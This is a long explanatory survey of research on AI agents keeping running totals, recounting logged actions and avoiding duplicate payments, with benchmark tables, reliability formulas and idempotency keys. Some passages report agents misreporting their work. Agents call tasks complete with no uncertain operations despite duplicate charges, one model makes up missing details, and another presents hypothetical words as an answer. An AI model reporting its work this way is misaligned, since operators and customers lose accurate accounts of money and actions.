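OOLONG is still used as a hard test. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (October 2026) chose OOLONG's synthetic part as a benchmark on which frontier models still had room to improve.

### The most frequent words

Kim, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *One ruler to measure them all*, gave models a long list of words and asked for the ten that occur most often, a task with nothing to classify and no amounts to read. In the easy form, each of those ten words occurs 30 times and every other word 3 times. In the hard form, the frequencies are 20 and 10. Kim and colleagues ran both forms in 26 languages, with lists of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

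A model could solve the easy form with very rough counts, because the common words occur ten times as often as the rest. Even so, average accuracy in English was 36.4%. In the hard form, no model got above 1%. Models often named only some of the ten words, and an incomplete list counted as wrong.

This task may exaggerate the difficulty of recounting refunds, because it needs a separate tally for every word in the list rather than a single total. It is closer to an agent having to find which customers have already had three refunds. The models tested, which include Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and o3-mini, are also old by now, and the study doesn't show how a 2026 model would do.

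OpenAI's o3-mini, on its high reasoning setting, reached its output limit on almost every list. Kim and colleagues had set the limit at 10,000 tokens, too few to write out a list of 128,000 tokens. But the model also reached the limit on the short lists, sometimes after writing more than the list contained. Kim and colleagues left attempts that ended without an answer out of their accuracy figures, so 36.4% is the share of returned answers that were correct.

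Some of the wrong answers would be hard to spot in an agent's report, because a model that hasn't managed to count can still produce an answer of the right form. Llama 3.1 8B answered one English question with "the", "and", "of" and other common English words, regardless of what was in the list. In a Japanese example, o3-mini named ten words and added that they came from a hypothetical analysis.

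On questions about a single fact, the same models scored above 80% in widely used languages. But when Kim and colleagues told models to answer "none" if the fact was missing, accuracy at 128,000 tokens fell by 32%, even though the fact was always there. A recount raises the same difficulty, because the model has to decide when there are no more records to find.

### When the agent has to fetch the records

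In OOLONG and the word task, everything the model needs is already in its context. An agent usually has to request its records through tools, a page or a message at a time, and it can stop before it has them all. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) has 15 office tasks that use simulated versions of email, calendars, spreadsheets, databases and an online shop. In one, the agent collects a student's final exam dates from course pages and emails and enters them in a spreadsheet.

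The instructions stay the same while the environment grows. A program adds courses, announcements, products or irrelevant messages until the tool results that an agent would need to read come to a chosen length, from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Each task has five versions at every length, which gives 75 attempts per model. A script then compares the final state of the environment with the correct one, and an attempt either passes or fails. These are the pass rates for five of the seven models:

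| Model | Context window | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200,000 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 400,000 | 72.0% | 60.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050,000 | 64.0% | 40.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 130,000 | 78.7% | 61.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 260,000 | 74.7% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.7% |

Part of the decline occurred because the software dropped the oldest text when a trajectory outgrew a model's context window. Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 therefore could not have had all the records for the largest environments in context at once. Gemini 3 Flash's context window was more than large enough at every length, but its score still fell from 64% to 17%.

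Zeng and colleagues read the trajectories and describe four kinds of failure that were rare in small environments. Three of them closely match the steps of a recount.

One is insufficient exploration. Asked to list all the products in a shop that met certain conditions, an agent fetched the first 100, found no match and stopped, although the shop had more than 200. An agent that did the same with refunds would report the total of the first page as the total for the day. Beyond 96,000 tokens, the average number of tool calls stopped rising for most models, even as the environment kept growing. At 128,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Flash's whole trajectory averaged 101,000 tokens, which is shorter than the tool results it needed to read. The two figures may come from slightly different tokenizers, but the model is very unlikely to have read everything in a typical attempt.

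Zeng and colleagues call another failure a decline in complex reasoning. In the exam task, an agent used the announcements on the course pages but ignored the exams that teachers had sent by email. It also never looked up which course each exam belonged to. An agent recounting refunds could make a similar mistake by totalling those in the payment system and leaving out those that another system handled.

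Agents also altered values they had already read correctly. One agent found a vibration reading of 1.61 for a machine and later recorded it as 2.46. OOLONG couldn't have revealed this kind of error, because its questions involve counting texts, not copying amounts from them. In a sum of refunds, one changed amount would make the total wrong.

The remaining failure was that agents followed instructions less well. For example, one changed the column names in a file after being told to keep them. That doesn't affect a total directly, but an agent that fails to follow one instruction may also fail to follow another about which refunds to include.

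Some changes to the agent's software helped. At 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 rose from 38.7% to 49.3% when it could write code that called the tools and returned only the result. Telling the model after each tool call how much context was left raised Gemini 3 Flash from 21.3% to 33.3%, but lowered DeepSeek V3.2 from 10.7% to 4.0%. Adding helper agents can make results worse. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 26.7% in Anthropic's agent framework, lower than in a simple loop. In some attempts it started helpers without the tools they needed, used up much of its context and eventually made up some of the missing details.

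### Agents that make payments

None of these three benchmarks measures how well an agent can total its own actions. OOLONG and the word task use text that other people wrote, and LOCA-bench grades the final state of the agent's environment. A direct test would have an agent issue refunds during other work, ask it how many it issued and what they add up to, and compare its answers with the payment record.

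*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) comes closer, because its agents move money. The benchmark has 50 tasks in two simulated banks. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol attempted each task eight times, for 1,600 attempts in all. The models met every requirement in 34% to 55% of attempts at tasks with a single set of instructions, and in 37% to 44% when a simulated colleague could step in with new information. These rates measure success on whole tasks, not the accuracy of totals, but the failures that Rupawalla traces include several mistakes in adding things up.

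In one task, the agent had to credit a customer for two returned payments and charge a fee for each. In 27 of 32 attempts, it deducted the fees when calculating the credits, then charged them again. In 23 of these, the customer received $14,597.89 instead of $14,942.09. The other four, all by Grok, also left out an earlier refund of $928.64, which outweighed the double charge and left the customer with too much money.

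A total can also be correct when the amounts that make it up are wrong. In another task, agents had to divide $40,000 among three partners. All 32 attempts paid out exactly $40,000, but in 15 of them one partner received $165 too much and the other two received $96.25 and $68.75 too little. The incorrect payments fit a calculation that left out $275 owed to the partnership.

In the example most like a refund limit, the agent had to work out how much a business could still pay its suppliers, which depended partly on how much it had already borrowed. All 32 attempts failed this check. In the attempt Rupawalla traces in detail, the agent found the borrowed amount in the bank's records but left it out of the calculation. A refund agent that made the same mistake could look up the $450 it had already paid and still treat the full $500 as available.

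## Carrying a total forward from step to step

An agent that carries a running total doesn't have to search its log, but it has to get every update right. The evidence on how long models can do this comes from controlled tasks in which they add numbers, update counters or work through an algorithm, not from logs of real refunds or deletions.

### The horizon formula

Suppose a model updates its total correctly with probability p at each step. The chance that it gets two steps right is p × p, and the chance that it gets H steps right is p^H. To find the point at which this chance has dropped to some level s, set p^H = s and take logarithms of both sides, which gives H ln(p) = ln(s), or

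H = ln(s) / ln(p)

H is the horizon length. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, its horizon at even odds of success (s = 0.5) is −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it is about 693 steps. When errors are rare, cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon about ten times as long.

Even odds are of little use to an agent with a spending limit, and the horizon shrinks a great deal when the required level is higher:

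| Step accuracy | Steps at a 50% chance of no error | Steps at a 99% chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |
| 99.998% | 34,657 | 502 |

So an agent that needs a 99% chance of 500 faultless updates can afford roughly one error in 50,000.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025; published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026) derives this formula and draws an optimistic lesson from it. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% doubles the horizon, even though the gain looks negligible on a test of single steps. The paper also states that the formula assumes constant step accuracy, independent errors and no self-correction. If errors become more frequent as the task goes on, the real horizon is shorter than the formula suggests.

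The formula requires an unbroken run of correct steps because an error in one total carries into every later one unless the model corrects it. Suppose a model makes one addition error in 100 steps, at step 8, and never corrects it. Its step accuracy is 99%, but 93 of its 100 stated totals are wrong, all by the same amount.

### A running sum, one word at a time

Sinha and colleagues measure real horizons by giving the model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn the model receives one word and must look up its number, add it to the running sum and state the new sum, without writing out any working. Its earlier answers stay in the conversation. The wide range of numbers makes a second mistake unlikely to cancel the first.

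Sinha and colleagues ran 100 such conversations for each of seven open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. By the formula, its average step accuracy was at most about 95.5%. Some failures were formatting errors, such as writing "39 + 51 = 90" where the instructions allowed only the sum, but the researchers checked that these weren't the main cause.

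The models stayed close to perfect over long conversations when they only had to return the number for a word, or only had to add two given numbers, so neither looking up nor adding explains the result. When they received the number directly and added it to their last stated sum, they did much better than at the full task, though their accuracy still fell slowly.

This last version is closest to a refund agent that is given the newest amount directly. An agent that first has to find the amount in an order record has a job closer to the full task, so how the software presents each event may matter as much as the addition.

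### Errors that lead to more errors

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversations went on, so the models were making new mistakes more often, not just carrying old ones forward. The measure compares each sum with the one before it, so a model that adds 46 correctly to a wrong sum is marked correct for that turn.

Accuracy could fall over a long task because the conversation gets longer or because it fills up with the model's own errors. Sinha and colleagues separated these causes by replacing the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format. They chose what share of these were wrong and measured accuracy at turn 100. If every earlier answer is right, any decline since turn 1 must come from length. If accuracy at turn 100 gets worse as the share of wrong answers goes up, length can't explain the difference, because it hasn't changed.

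With a fully correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, while models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, remained almost perfect. But wrong answers in the history made all of these models less accurate, including the largest. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because models learn to predict likely continuations of a text, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

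They looked for the same pattern in annotated failures from three agent benchmarks, and judged that about 20% of the failures in GAIA, 33% in WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld resembled it. These figures are rough because they classified the failures by hand, the sample contained only failed runs, and an agent that repeats a bad search isn't necessarily showing the effect that the rewritten sums isolate.

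One remedy was to show the model only its most recent turns, which improved Gemma3 12B's performance considerably. This can work because a running sum depends only on the previous total and the new number. However, if the previous total is wrong, the model can't recount to correct it, because the earlier events are no longer in its context.

Telling models to check their previous sum and recalculate it from the beginning worked less well. The Gemma3 models did better in early turns, then ran out of context because the checks were so long. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

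### Correcting the record without correcting the payment

Software that corrects wrong entries in an agent's history can make the running total wrong if those mistakes had effects outside the conversation. If a refund agent paid $900 instead of $90 and the software rewrites the entry as $90, the error no longer appears in the log and the total is $810 too low. This problem doesn't arise in the dictionary task because nothing in it exists outside the conversation.

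Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested edits to an agent's history with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In one benchmark, agents fill in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up values with tools. The researchers stopped runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value and had another model continue from that point. When given a truthful note identifying the error and the correct value, the model got 66% of the next entries right, compared with 51% when given an empty note of the same length. When the history was changed to show the agent entering the correct value, but the grid still held the wrong one, the model got 44% right, compared with 50% when the history was left unchanged.

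In a second benchmark, the agents worked with simulated apps and a database. When the database didn't contain a change, the agents finished 45% of tasks after a message that the change had failed and 28% after a message that it had succeeded. When the database did contain the change, the rates were 38% and 49%. These rates measure how often the agents finished tasks, not how often they kept correct totals, and the two edits to the grid history differed in more than whether they were true. Still, these results are a good reason to keep the $900 in the log and add a correction.

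### What size and reasoning change

Larger models kept the running sum correct for more turns, and the gains did not level off across the sizes that Sinha and colleagues tested. Greater size helped models handle long conversations but did not reduce self-conditioning.

Reasoning mode removed the effect of earlier wrong answers on later accuracy, at least in the Qwen3 models. With reasoning on, their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same whether the earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Asking the Gemma3 models to think step by step didn't remove this effect, even when the researchers generated a written calculation for each earlier turn.

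Sinha and colleagues read the Qwen3 reasoning and found that it didn't refer back to the previous answers. So these models were probably recounting from the words and the dictionary each time instead of carrying the total forward, which would explain why errors in earlier answers did no harm. But a refund agent that reasons this way would be protected from its own wrong totals only while it can still see the individual refunds.

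Reasoning also made a large difference when a model received many words at once and had to return one sum. Here Sinha and colleagues searched for the longest list on which a model was right at least 80% of the time. Without any written working, none of the large models they tried could handle more than six words, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, managed more than 100. These were the results for some of the leading reasoning models of 2025:

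| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied steps at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 19 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 5 |

The last column applies the horizon formula to the measured lengths, which assumes constant accuracy. If accuracy stays near 100% and then collapses, as it does when models count identical items, the true figures would be higher. But the column shows why a headline result of more than 2,000 steps doesn't mean an agent can be trusted to keep a running total for that long. The models were also reading one long list, not taking 2,176 separate turns.

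### Tests with newer models

No later study repeats the dictionary experiment on the models of late 2026, but several are similar. Models that must answer without written reasoning have hardly improved. *Think Fast* (2026) tested how many links a model can follow from one item to the next before it answers, and found that the best models are reliable over five or six. The large models of 2025 had about the same limit on the dictionary sums.

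With reasoning, models can handle much longer chains. In Dai and Fan's work, two newer models managed 320 additions and subtractions. Errors still accumulate, though. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026), which tested models on chains of equivalences, a later version of DeepSeek-R1 was wrong less than 1% of the time, but its error rate rose with the length of the chain.

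Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argue that the formula's constant step accuracy is itself wrong. In their model, the error rate at step d is

ε(d) = ε_0 + g·d

where ε_0 is the starting rate and g is the amount by which it grows at each step. They write g as a ratio of two quantities and fit it to the way accuracy declines on longer problems, which gives about 0.001. The chance of m faultless steps is then at most

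exp(−m·ε_0 − g·m(m + 1)/2)

If the error rate stays at 2% per step, a model has an even chance of still having the correct total after about 34 steps. If the rate starts at 2% and grows by 0.1 percentage points per step, that falls to 22 steps. The difference is modest over a short task, but the expected number of extra errors grows with the square of the number of steps, so an extrapolation from a 20-step test to a 500-step task could be far too optimistic.

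In their main test, a model has to find a series of moves that turns one arrangement of items into another. Across twelve models, accuracy fell below 50% at depths of 19 to 31 moves. These depths don't apply directly to running totals, because the model has to search for the moves as well as track a whole arrangement. The growth in the error rate is also inferred from success on puzzles of different depths. Guo and colleagues did not measure how often a model errs at step 20 after 19 correct steps, which is the rate used in the formula.

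### A counter that goes up by one

The easiest total to carry is a count, since every update adds one. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a series of 400 records, with the model's reasoning turned off. For each record, the model had to write how many it had processed so far, copy a code and add two small numbers. The count was correct in all 8,000 updates across 20 runs.

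This result is very different from that for the dictionary sums, and Serval attributes the difference to the simpler update. A model whose last line began with 212 can write 213 by continuing the pattern. Still, 8,000 faultless updates are too few to establish the reliability that a strict limit might require. If errors are independent, the true error rate could still be about one in 2,700. Showing that it is below one in 50,000 would take about 150,000 faultless updates.

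Irrelevant text also disrupted the counter. When Serval put a block of it in front of every record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, while the other parts of the task showed no clear decline. On one of the two machines, 5,072 of the 8,000 lines had the wrong count. An agent's log is full of such interruptions, so a test with only the records makes the counter look more reliable than it would be in agent work.

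In another experiment, Serval changed one of the model's own answers to make the count 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the false figure and was still exactly 10 too high about 20 steps later. Because every update after the change was correct, this is inheritance rather than self-conditioning, and an accuracy score for single updates would miss the error.

A reminder of the correct count before each message returned the model to that count within one or two steps. It also countered the effect of the irrelevant text. Over 200 steps, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs without the reminder and in none with it. Neutral text of the same length didn't help. A single reminder after the first error was much less dependable: only 4 of the 15 runs that needed one stayed correct to the end. The reminders came from software that already had the correct count, so the experiment shows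 that a model will use a correct total when given one, but not how an agent would get that total.

### An algorithm in 196 tool calls

Agents often have to pass values from one tool call to the next. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, tested this with MD5, a standard algorithm that turns a text into a 128-bit value called a digest. MD5 keeps four 32-bit numbers and updates them in each of 64 rounds. Every round depends on the one before, so one wrong digit makes the digest wrong.

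The model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, had a tool for each operation. It had to call the tools in the right order with the right numbers, and rearrange the four numbers after every round. A short text takes 196 calls. Pai and Xian avoided well-known examples so that the model couldn't recall the answer, and they compared each call with the correct sequence.

On the researchers' main provider, 34 runs produced a digest, and 21 of those digests (62%) were correct. Another 71 runs ended without a digest, some because the researchers broke them off during development and others because the model looped or stopped early. Counting all 105 logged runs, the success rate was 20%. By the horizon formula, a 62% success rate corresponds to about one error in 400 calls, and 20% to about one in 120. Both rates are higher than the 14% that 99% accuracy per step would give over 196 calls. On a second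 provider, the same model never produced a correct digest.

Runs failed unless the model's reasoning from earlier turns stayed in its context. When exactly the same text was moved into the model's ordinary replies, runs usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. This seems to conflict with the dictionary task, where the Qwen3 models did well although the software deleted their reasoning after every turn. The difference is probably that the dictionary and the list of words contain everything needed to start the sum again. A model partway through MD5 can't restart so easily, and its reasoning may be the only record of which number goes where.

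In a harder version, Pai and Xian replaced the tools with more copies of the same model, which did the arithmetic themselves. When a copy made a mistake, it had typically found the correct sum but then subtracted the wrong multiple of 2^32 in the "wrap-around" that keeps a number within 32 bits. To catch such mistakes, the software requested three independent answers to each operation and used the one that at least two agreed on.

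If a single answer is wrong 1% of the time and the errors are independent, at least two of three voters will be wrong about 0.03% of the time. Over 196 operations, voting would raise the chance of getting every calculation right from 14% to about 94%. In Sinha and colleagues' dictionary task, voting on each new sum helped only slightly. The voters there all had the same long history in context, so they may well have made the same mistakes. Pai and Xian's voters each received one small calculation in a fresh context.

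Voting couldn't fix errors in what the main model passed on. Most of the failed runs went wrong because the main model rearranged the four numbers incorrectly, or skipped or repeated a step, and correcting all the arithmetic didn't fix them. Seven long runs skipped from round 39 to round 48 and continued from there. A refund agent that did the same would leave out eight payments, add the others correctly and report a plausible total.

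### Why reasoning helps with sums but not with identical items

With reasoning, models could add hundreds of numbers in a single turn instead of a handful, but Dai and Fan found that reasoning did not change the median capacity for counting identical items. These results seem backwards, since adding is surely harder than counting.

The two results are consistent if performance depends on whether the model can find its place again. In the dictionary task, it can write the sum so far next to the word it has just processed, then move on to the next word. In a row of identical letters, nothing distinguishes the position where a partial count belongs. Single words are imperfect markers, since a list of 2,176 words drawn from only 100 contains each one about 22 times on average. But a given run of three words will almost never occur twice, so it is enough to mark a position.

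The two tasks also differ in how well models do without written working. Large models could add no more than six dictionary values this way, while models commonly count several dozen identical items. Models can evidently estimate the number of items in a uniform row in a single pass, using a method that doesn't carry over to varied sums. Reasoning therefore had much more room to improve the sums than the counts.

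Dai and Fan have more direct evidence from a task about objects that swap places. In one model, Gemma 4 26B, they replaced part of the internal state with the state from a different series of swaps. This often shifted the model's immediate answer towards the one that fit the other series. When the model was allowed to reason, it went back to the written swaps and undid the change in 38 of 39 cases.

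The comparison is imperfect because Sinha and colleagues required 80% accuracy, Dai and Fan required only a bare majority, and the two teams mostly tested different models. Gemini 3.7 Flash is also an exception, since its limit was lower for additions and subtractions than for identical letters.

If the explanation is right, calling a task a "sum" or a "count" doesn't reliably predict whether reasoning will help. Adding up 300 refunds of $90 with no order numbers amounts to counting identical items, so reasoning should help little. But an agent that writes the new count after each deletion, as Qwen3-8B did with its records, can add to the last figure instead of having to find its place in a long row of identical confirmations.

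## Which events belong in the total

An agent can add correctly and still report the wrong total if it is wrong about which events happened. For example, a payment can go through without a confirmation, and an agent that retries may pay twice. The evidence on how often this happens comes from simulated services with deliberate faults, not from logs of real refunds, messages or deletions.

### Five refunds, six payments

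Suppose the refund agent has to pay five refunds of $90. The third call moves the money but times out before a reply arrives, so the agent repeats the call and gets a confirmation. It ends with five confirmations and reports $450, but $540 has left the account, which is $40 over the limit. The last refund appeared to fit within the limit because the agent's running total was $360, when it had already paid $450.

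But a timeout can also mean that the payment never happened, in which case the agent was right to try again. These are the day's totals in both cases:

| What the total counts | The timed-out call moved the money | The timed-out call did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Calls attempted | 6 ($540) | 6 ($540) |
| Successes reported | 5 ($450) | 5 ($450) |
| Effects that occurred | 6 ($540) | 5 ($450) |
| Distinct intended effects | 5 ($450) | 5 ($450) |
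| Net effects after any reversal | 5 ($450) | 5 ($450) |

Calls attempted are all requests, including those that failed. Successes reported are the calls that returned a confirmation. Effects that occurred are the changes outside the model, which here are payments. Distinct intended effects are the intended refunds that went through, each counted once even if the agent paid it more than once. Net effects are the payments that remain after reversals. The table assumes that someone later reverses the extra $90.

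The agent's own trajectory shows only the first two rows, which are the same in both cases. Recounting the trajectory more carefully therefore can't reveal the extra payment. That payment is a duplicate write, which is a second execution of an action that was meant to happen once.

### Which total answers which question

If the $500 limit is meant to cap how much money can leave the account before a person checks, it applies to effects that occurred. These total $540, and a later reversal doesn't change that. An accountant calculating the final cost of the day's refunds needs the net figure of $450. A support manager counting how many of the five refunds are done needs the number of distinct intended effects. Calls attempted matter when a service limits how many requests a client may send. Successes reported are mainly useful for comparison with the service's own records.

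A limit on the net total would be much weaker. An agent could pay $500 to the wrong people, reverse the payment and pay $500 again without the net total ever exceeding the limit, although $1,000 had left the account. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, records both the effects that occurred and those that remained at the end. Li counts a duplicate even if the agent undoes it, because "a refunded double charge was still charged".

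For email, the net figure is rarely useful, since nobody can take back a message that someone has read, and an apology for a duplicate adds another message to the total. For deletions, the net figure is the number of files still missing after some are restored. The count of all deletions, including those later undone, shows how much the agent has done.

### Partial refunds, group emails and folders

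These definitions work only once someone has decided what counts as one event. If a customer returns two items from a $90 order and gets $45 back for each, the agent has made two refunds on one order. The sum is $90 either way, but the count is 2 if each refund is an event and 1 if each order is. The two refunds also share an order number and amount, so software that uses those fields to remove duplicates would record only $45.

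One email to 500 recipients is one call and one message, but 500 deliveries. Suppose the call times out after 250 deliveries and the agent sends the email again to everyone. The agent has made two calls and seen one success, while the service has delivered 750 copies to 500 people. The agent should count 750 toward a cap on total recipients, but answer 500 if asked how many customers know the news. It should have sent the second email only to the 250 people who hadn't received the first. When Li tested four models on a similar fault, in which a database request stopped halfway through a batch of rows, the models duplicated something in 25% of episodes.

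Deleting a folder of 120 files takes one call, but it exceeds a limit of 100 files. If that call times out after the folder is gone, a second attempt may return an error because nothing is left to delete. The agent has then made two calls and seen neither succeed, but 120 files are gone. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) reports this pattern in a simulated support system that allowed a change only if a case was in the expected state. In all 17 trials of each type of fault, the service rejected the repeated request because the first had already gone through.

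A repeated deletion is usually harmless, but if a colleague has put new files in a folder of the same name, the second call deletes those too.

### How often agents repeat an action

On six simulated services, Li had agents do ordinary office tasks, such as billing several customers and then telling the finance department. The instructions said to perform every action exactly once. A program could inject one of twelve faults into a chosen call, and it afterwards checked the services' own records for duplicates. The experiments covered nine models, three commercial agent programs, a simple agent loop, and 15 recovery conditions, which ranged from extra advice in the prompt to software that intercepted repeated calls. Li graded 25,930 task attempts in total.

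In the main experiment, the share of attempts with a duplicate depended heavily on the fault:

| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Six stronger models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| It ran, but the reply was lost | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| It ran, but the service returned an error | Server error | 8% | 47% |
| It ran 90 seconds after the agent sent it | Timeout | 56% | 70–71% |
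| The network delivered it twice | Success | 74% | 75% |

When a reply went missing, the stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, almost always checked whether the action had happened before trying again. They therefore rarely made the mistake in the refund example, as long as the payment was already visible. Agents were rarely too cautious to act. When the request had never run, they completed the task 99% of the time and made a duplicate in only 0.6% of cases.

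The same habit fails when the agent has sent the first request but it has not yet taken effect. In one attempt, Claude Opus 5.5 posted an announcement on a simulated LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, didn't find the announcement and posted it again. The original then appeared, 90 seconds after the agent had sent it. GPT-6 Astra created duplicates in 25% of attempts with this fault, compared with 72% for Grok 4.7. In one similar attempt, GPT-6 Astra asked a human operator instead of guessing.

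Models sometimes duplicated more actions when they had a way to check whether an action had already happened. When the service offered no lookup, the stronger models asked the operator in 87% of cases and duplicated 13% of actions. When a lookup was available, they relied on it and duplicated 28% to 31%. The operator always answered correctly, so asking might work less well in a real office, but the comparison shows how easily models can mistake an empty search result for proof that nothing happened.

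Telling the models to act exactly once also reduced duplicates. When Li removed that instruction for six of the models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that an immediate check could resolve, and from 58% to 71% for delayed requests. A refund agent whose instructions don't mention duplicates may therefore do worse than the table suggests.

Sometimes the agent's software repeats a call without telling the model. When Li added this common kind of automatic retry, the share of attempts with a duplicate rose to 50%. The model sees one request and one success, so even its count of attempted calls is too low.

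### What agents report afterwards

Each agent ended with a report that gave the task's status and listed any operations whose outcome was uncertain. In the main experiment, 1,279 attempts contained at least one duplicate. Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of them, and in 80% they also listed no uncertain operations, so a reader of those reports would have had no reason to look for an extra charge.

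This is partly unavoidable, because an agent whose request arrives twice sees only an ordinary success. Judging by the published rates, such cases probably make up nearly half of the 1,279. But even if agents reported all of these as completed with nothing uncertain, they must also have named nothing uncertain in more than half of the rest, most of which involved a timeout or an error. The reports listed operations, not totals, but an agent can hardly include a duplicate in a running total if it doesn't recognize it.

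### Checking before trying again

Software can check whether an agent's action took effect before repeating it. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, placed such a check between one model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, and a set of simulated tools. When a tool call returns an unclear result, the software looks up whether the intended change is in place. If it is, the software reports success. If it isn't, the software repeats the call once. If the lookup is also unclear, the software waits.

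The model had two tasks: activating a customer's account and sending one welcome message, and recording an invoice. It attempted each task 25 times at each of three fault levels, with and without the check, for 300 runs in all. These are the shares of runs with a duplicate:

| Task | Faults | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activate a customer | Low | 20% | 0% |
| Activate a customer | Medium | 44% | 16% |
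| Activate a customer | High | 72% | 20% |
| Record an invoice | Low | 32% | 0% |
| Record an invoice | Medium | 52% | 16% |
| Record an invoice | High | 76% | 20% |

The check clearly helped, but the comparison overstates its benefit. The model without the check had instructions to retry immediately without first looking at the outcome, so its results don't show what it would have done by itself. With only 25 runs per cell, the differences at low and medium fault levels on the customer task could also be due to chance.

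In a separate run of the customer task, checking without retrying produced duplicates in 20% of attempts, compared with 28% for checking and then retrying. Checking without retrying also completed slightly more tasks. Each retry is another chance for an error. Some of the remaining duplicates are expected, because the simulated lookups could return old information.

Li proves that better checking can't solve the problem of requests in flight. Suppose an agent always completes its task within a time T, even when the original request never runs. It can do this only by sending the request again before T. If the original is instead slow and runs after T, every lookup until then gives the same answer as if it had never run. The agent therefore sends the request again, and the action happens twice. An agent that relies on checking alone can avoid this only by waiting longer than the slowest request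 could take.

Waiting before checking works well if the delay is short and known. When every delayed request ran after 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of attempts right. When the delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, software that waited an hour got 84% right, and attempts took an average of 50 simulated minutes.

### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is an identifier that lets a service recognize a repeated request. The agent's software attaches a unique key to the refund request and, if the call times out, resends it with the same key. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the company saves the result of the first request with a given key and returns it for any repeat. In the example, the second call would return the confirmation of the first payment, and the account would lose $450 instead of $540.

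Keys also work when the first request is still in flight, since whichever copy runs first uses up the key. Li's simulation had eleven kinds of action that could produce duplicates, and at first only two of them accepted keys. When Li made all of them accept keys, duplicates from delayed requests fell from 61% to 9% of attempts across four models, and duplicates from double delivery fell from 74% to 7%. The models attached keys 98% of the time without further instruction.

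The remaining failures came from using keys inconsistently. The agent repeated a delayed request with its original key 432 times, and none of these repeats produced a duplicate. In another 56 repeats, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of these produced a duplicate. In two cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both retries duplicated the action.

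Models can also pick the wrong key. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave models the original key and asked what to do after a timeout. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Luna reused the right key in all 40 attempts. When the prompt also contained an invalid key labeled "Candidate recovery key", it used the right one in only 10 of 40. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra used the right key every time.

A key prevents duplicates only if the service recognizes it. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested agent software that automatically repeated failed calls. For two small Llama models, adding keys lowered the share of trials with duplicates only from 53% to 45%, because three of the twelve tasks used a service that recognized keys. After the researchers added support for keys to all twelve tasks, two newer models produced no duplicates.

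Each key must also identify one intended action. Sah and colleagues calculate keys from the task, the tool and the values in the call, so identical calls within a task get the same key. The service would treat the second of the two $45 refunds on one order as a repeat and return the first confirmation. The agent would report $90 in refunds, but the customer would have received only $45. Mansoor and colleagues include the time, rounded to an interval, in their formula. Identical refunds then get different keys if they are far enough apart, but a retry just after the interval ends also gets a new key and could pay the customer again. Giving each intended refund a unique number, saved before the first attempt, avoids both problems.

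Saved keys can expire too. Stripe may delete a key once it is at least 24 hours old, and then treats a request with that key as new. An agent that resumes an unfinished refund two days later can't rely on the old key to prevent a second refund.

### When the outcome is still unknown

An idempotency key prevents a second payment, but it doesn't always show whether the first one has happened. The IETF's draft internet standard *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (2025) recommends that a service return a conflict error if a repeat request arrives while the original is still running. An agent that receives this error knows that the refund is in progress, but not whether it will succeed.

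A key guarantees that the refund happens at most once, but an exact total depends on whether it happened at all. Xu tested this difference by crashing agent software just after an action took effect. With keys but no check of the service's records after the restart, the software produced no duplicates in 100 crashes but couldn't determine in any of them whether the action had happened. With the check, it could determine this in all 100. The test replayed stored model responses on simulated services, so it measures the software and not the models' judgement.

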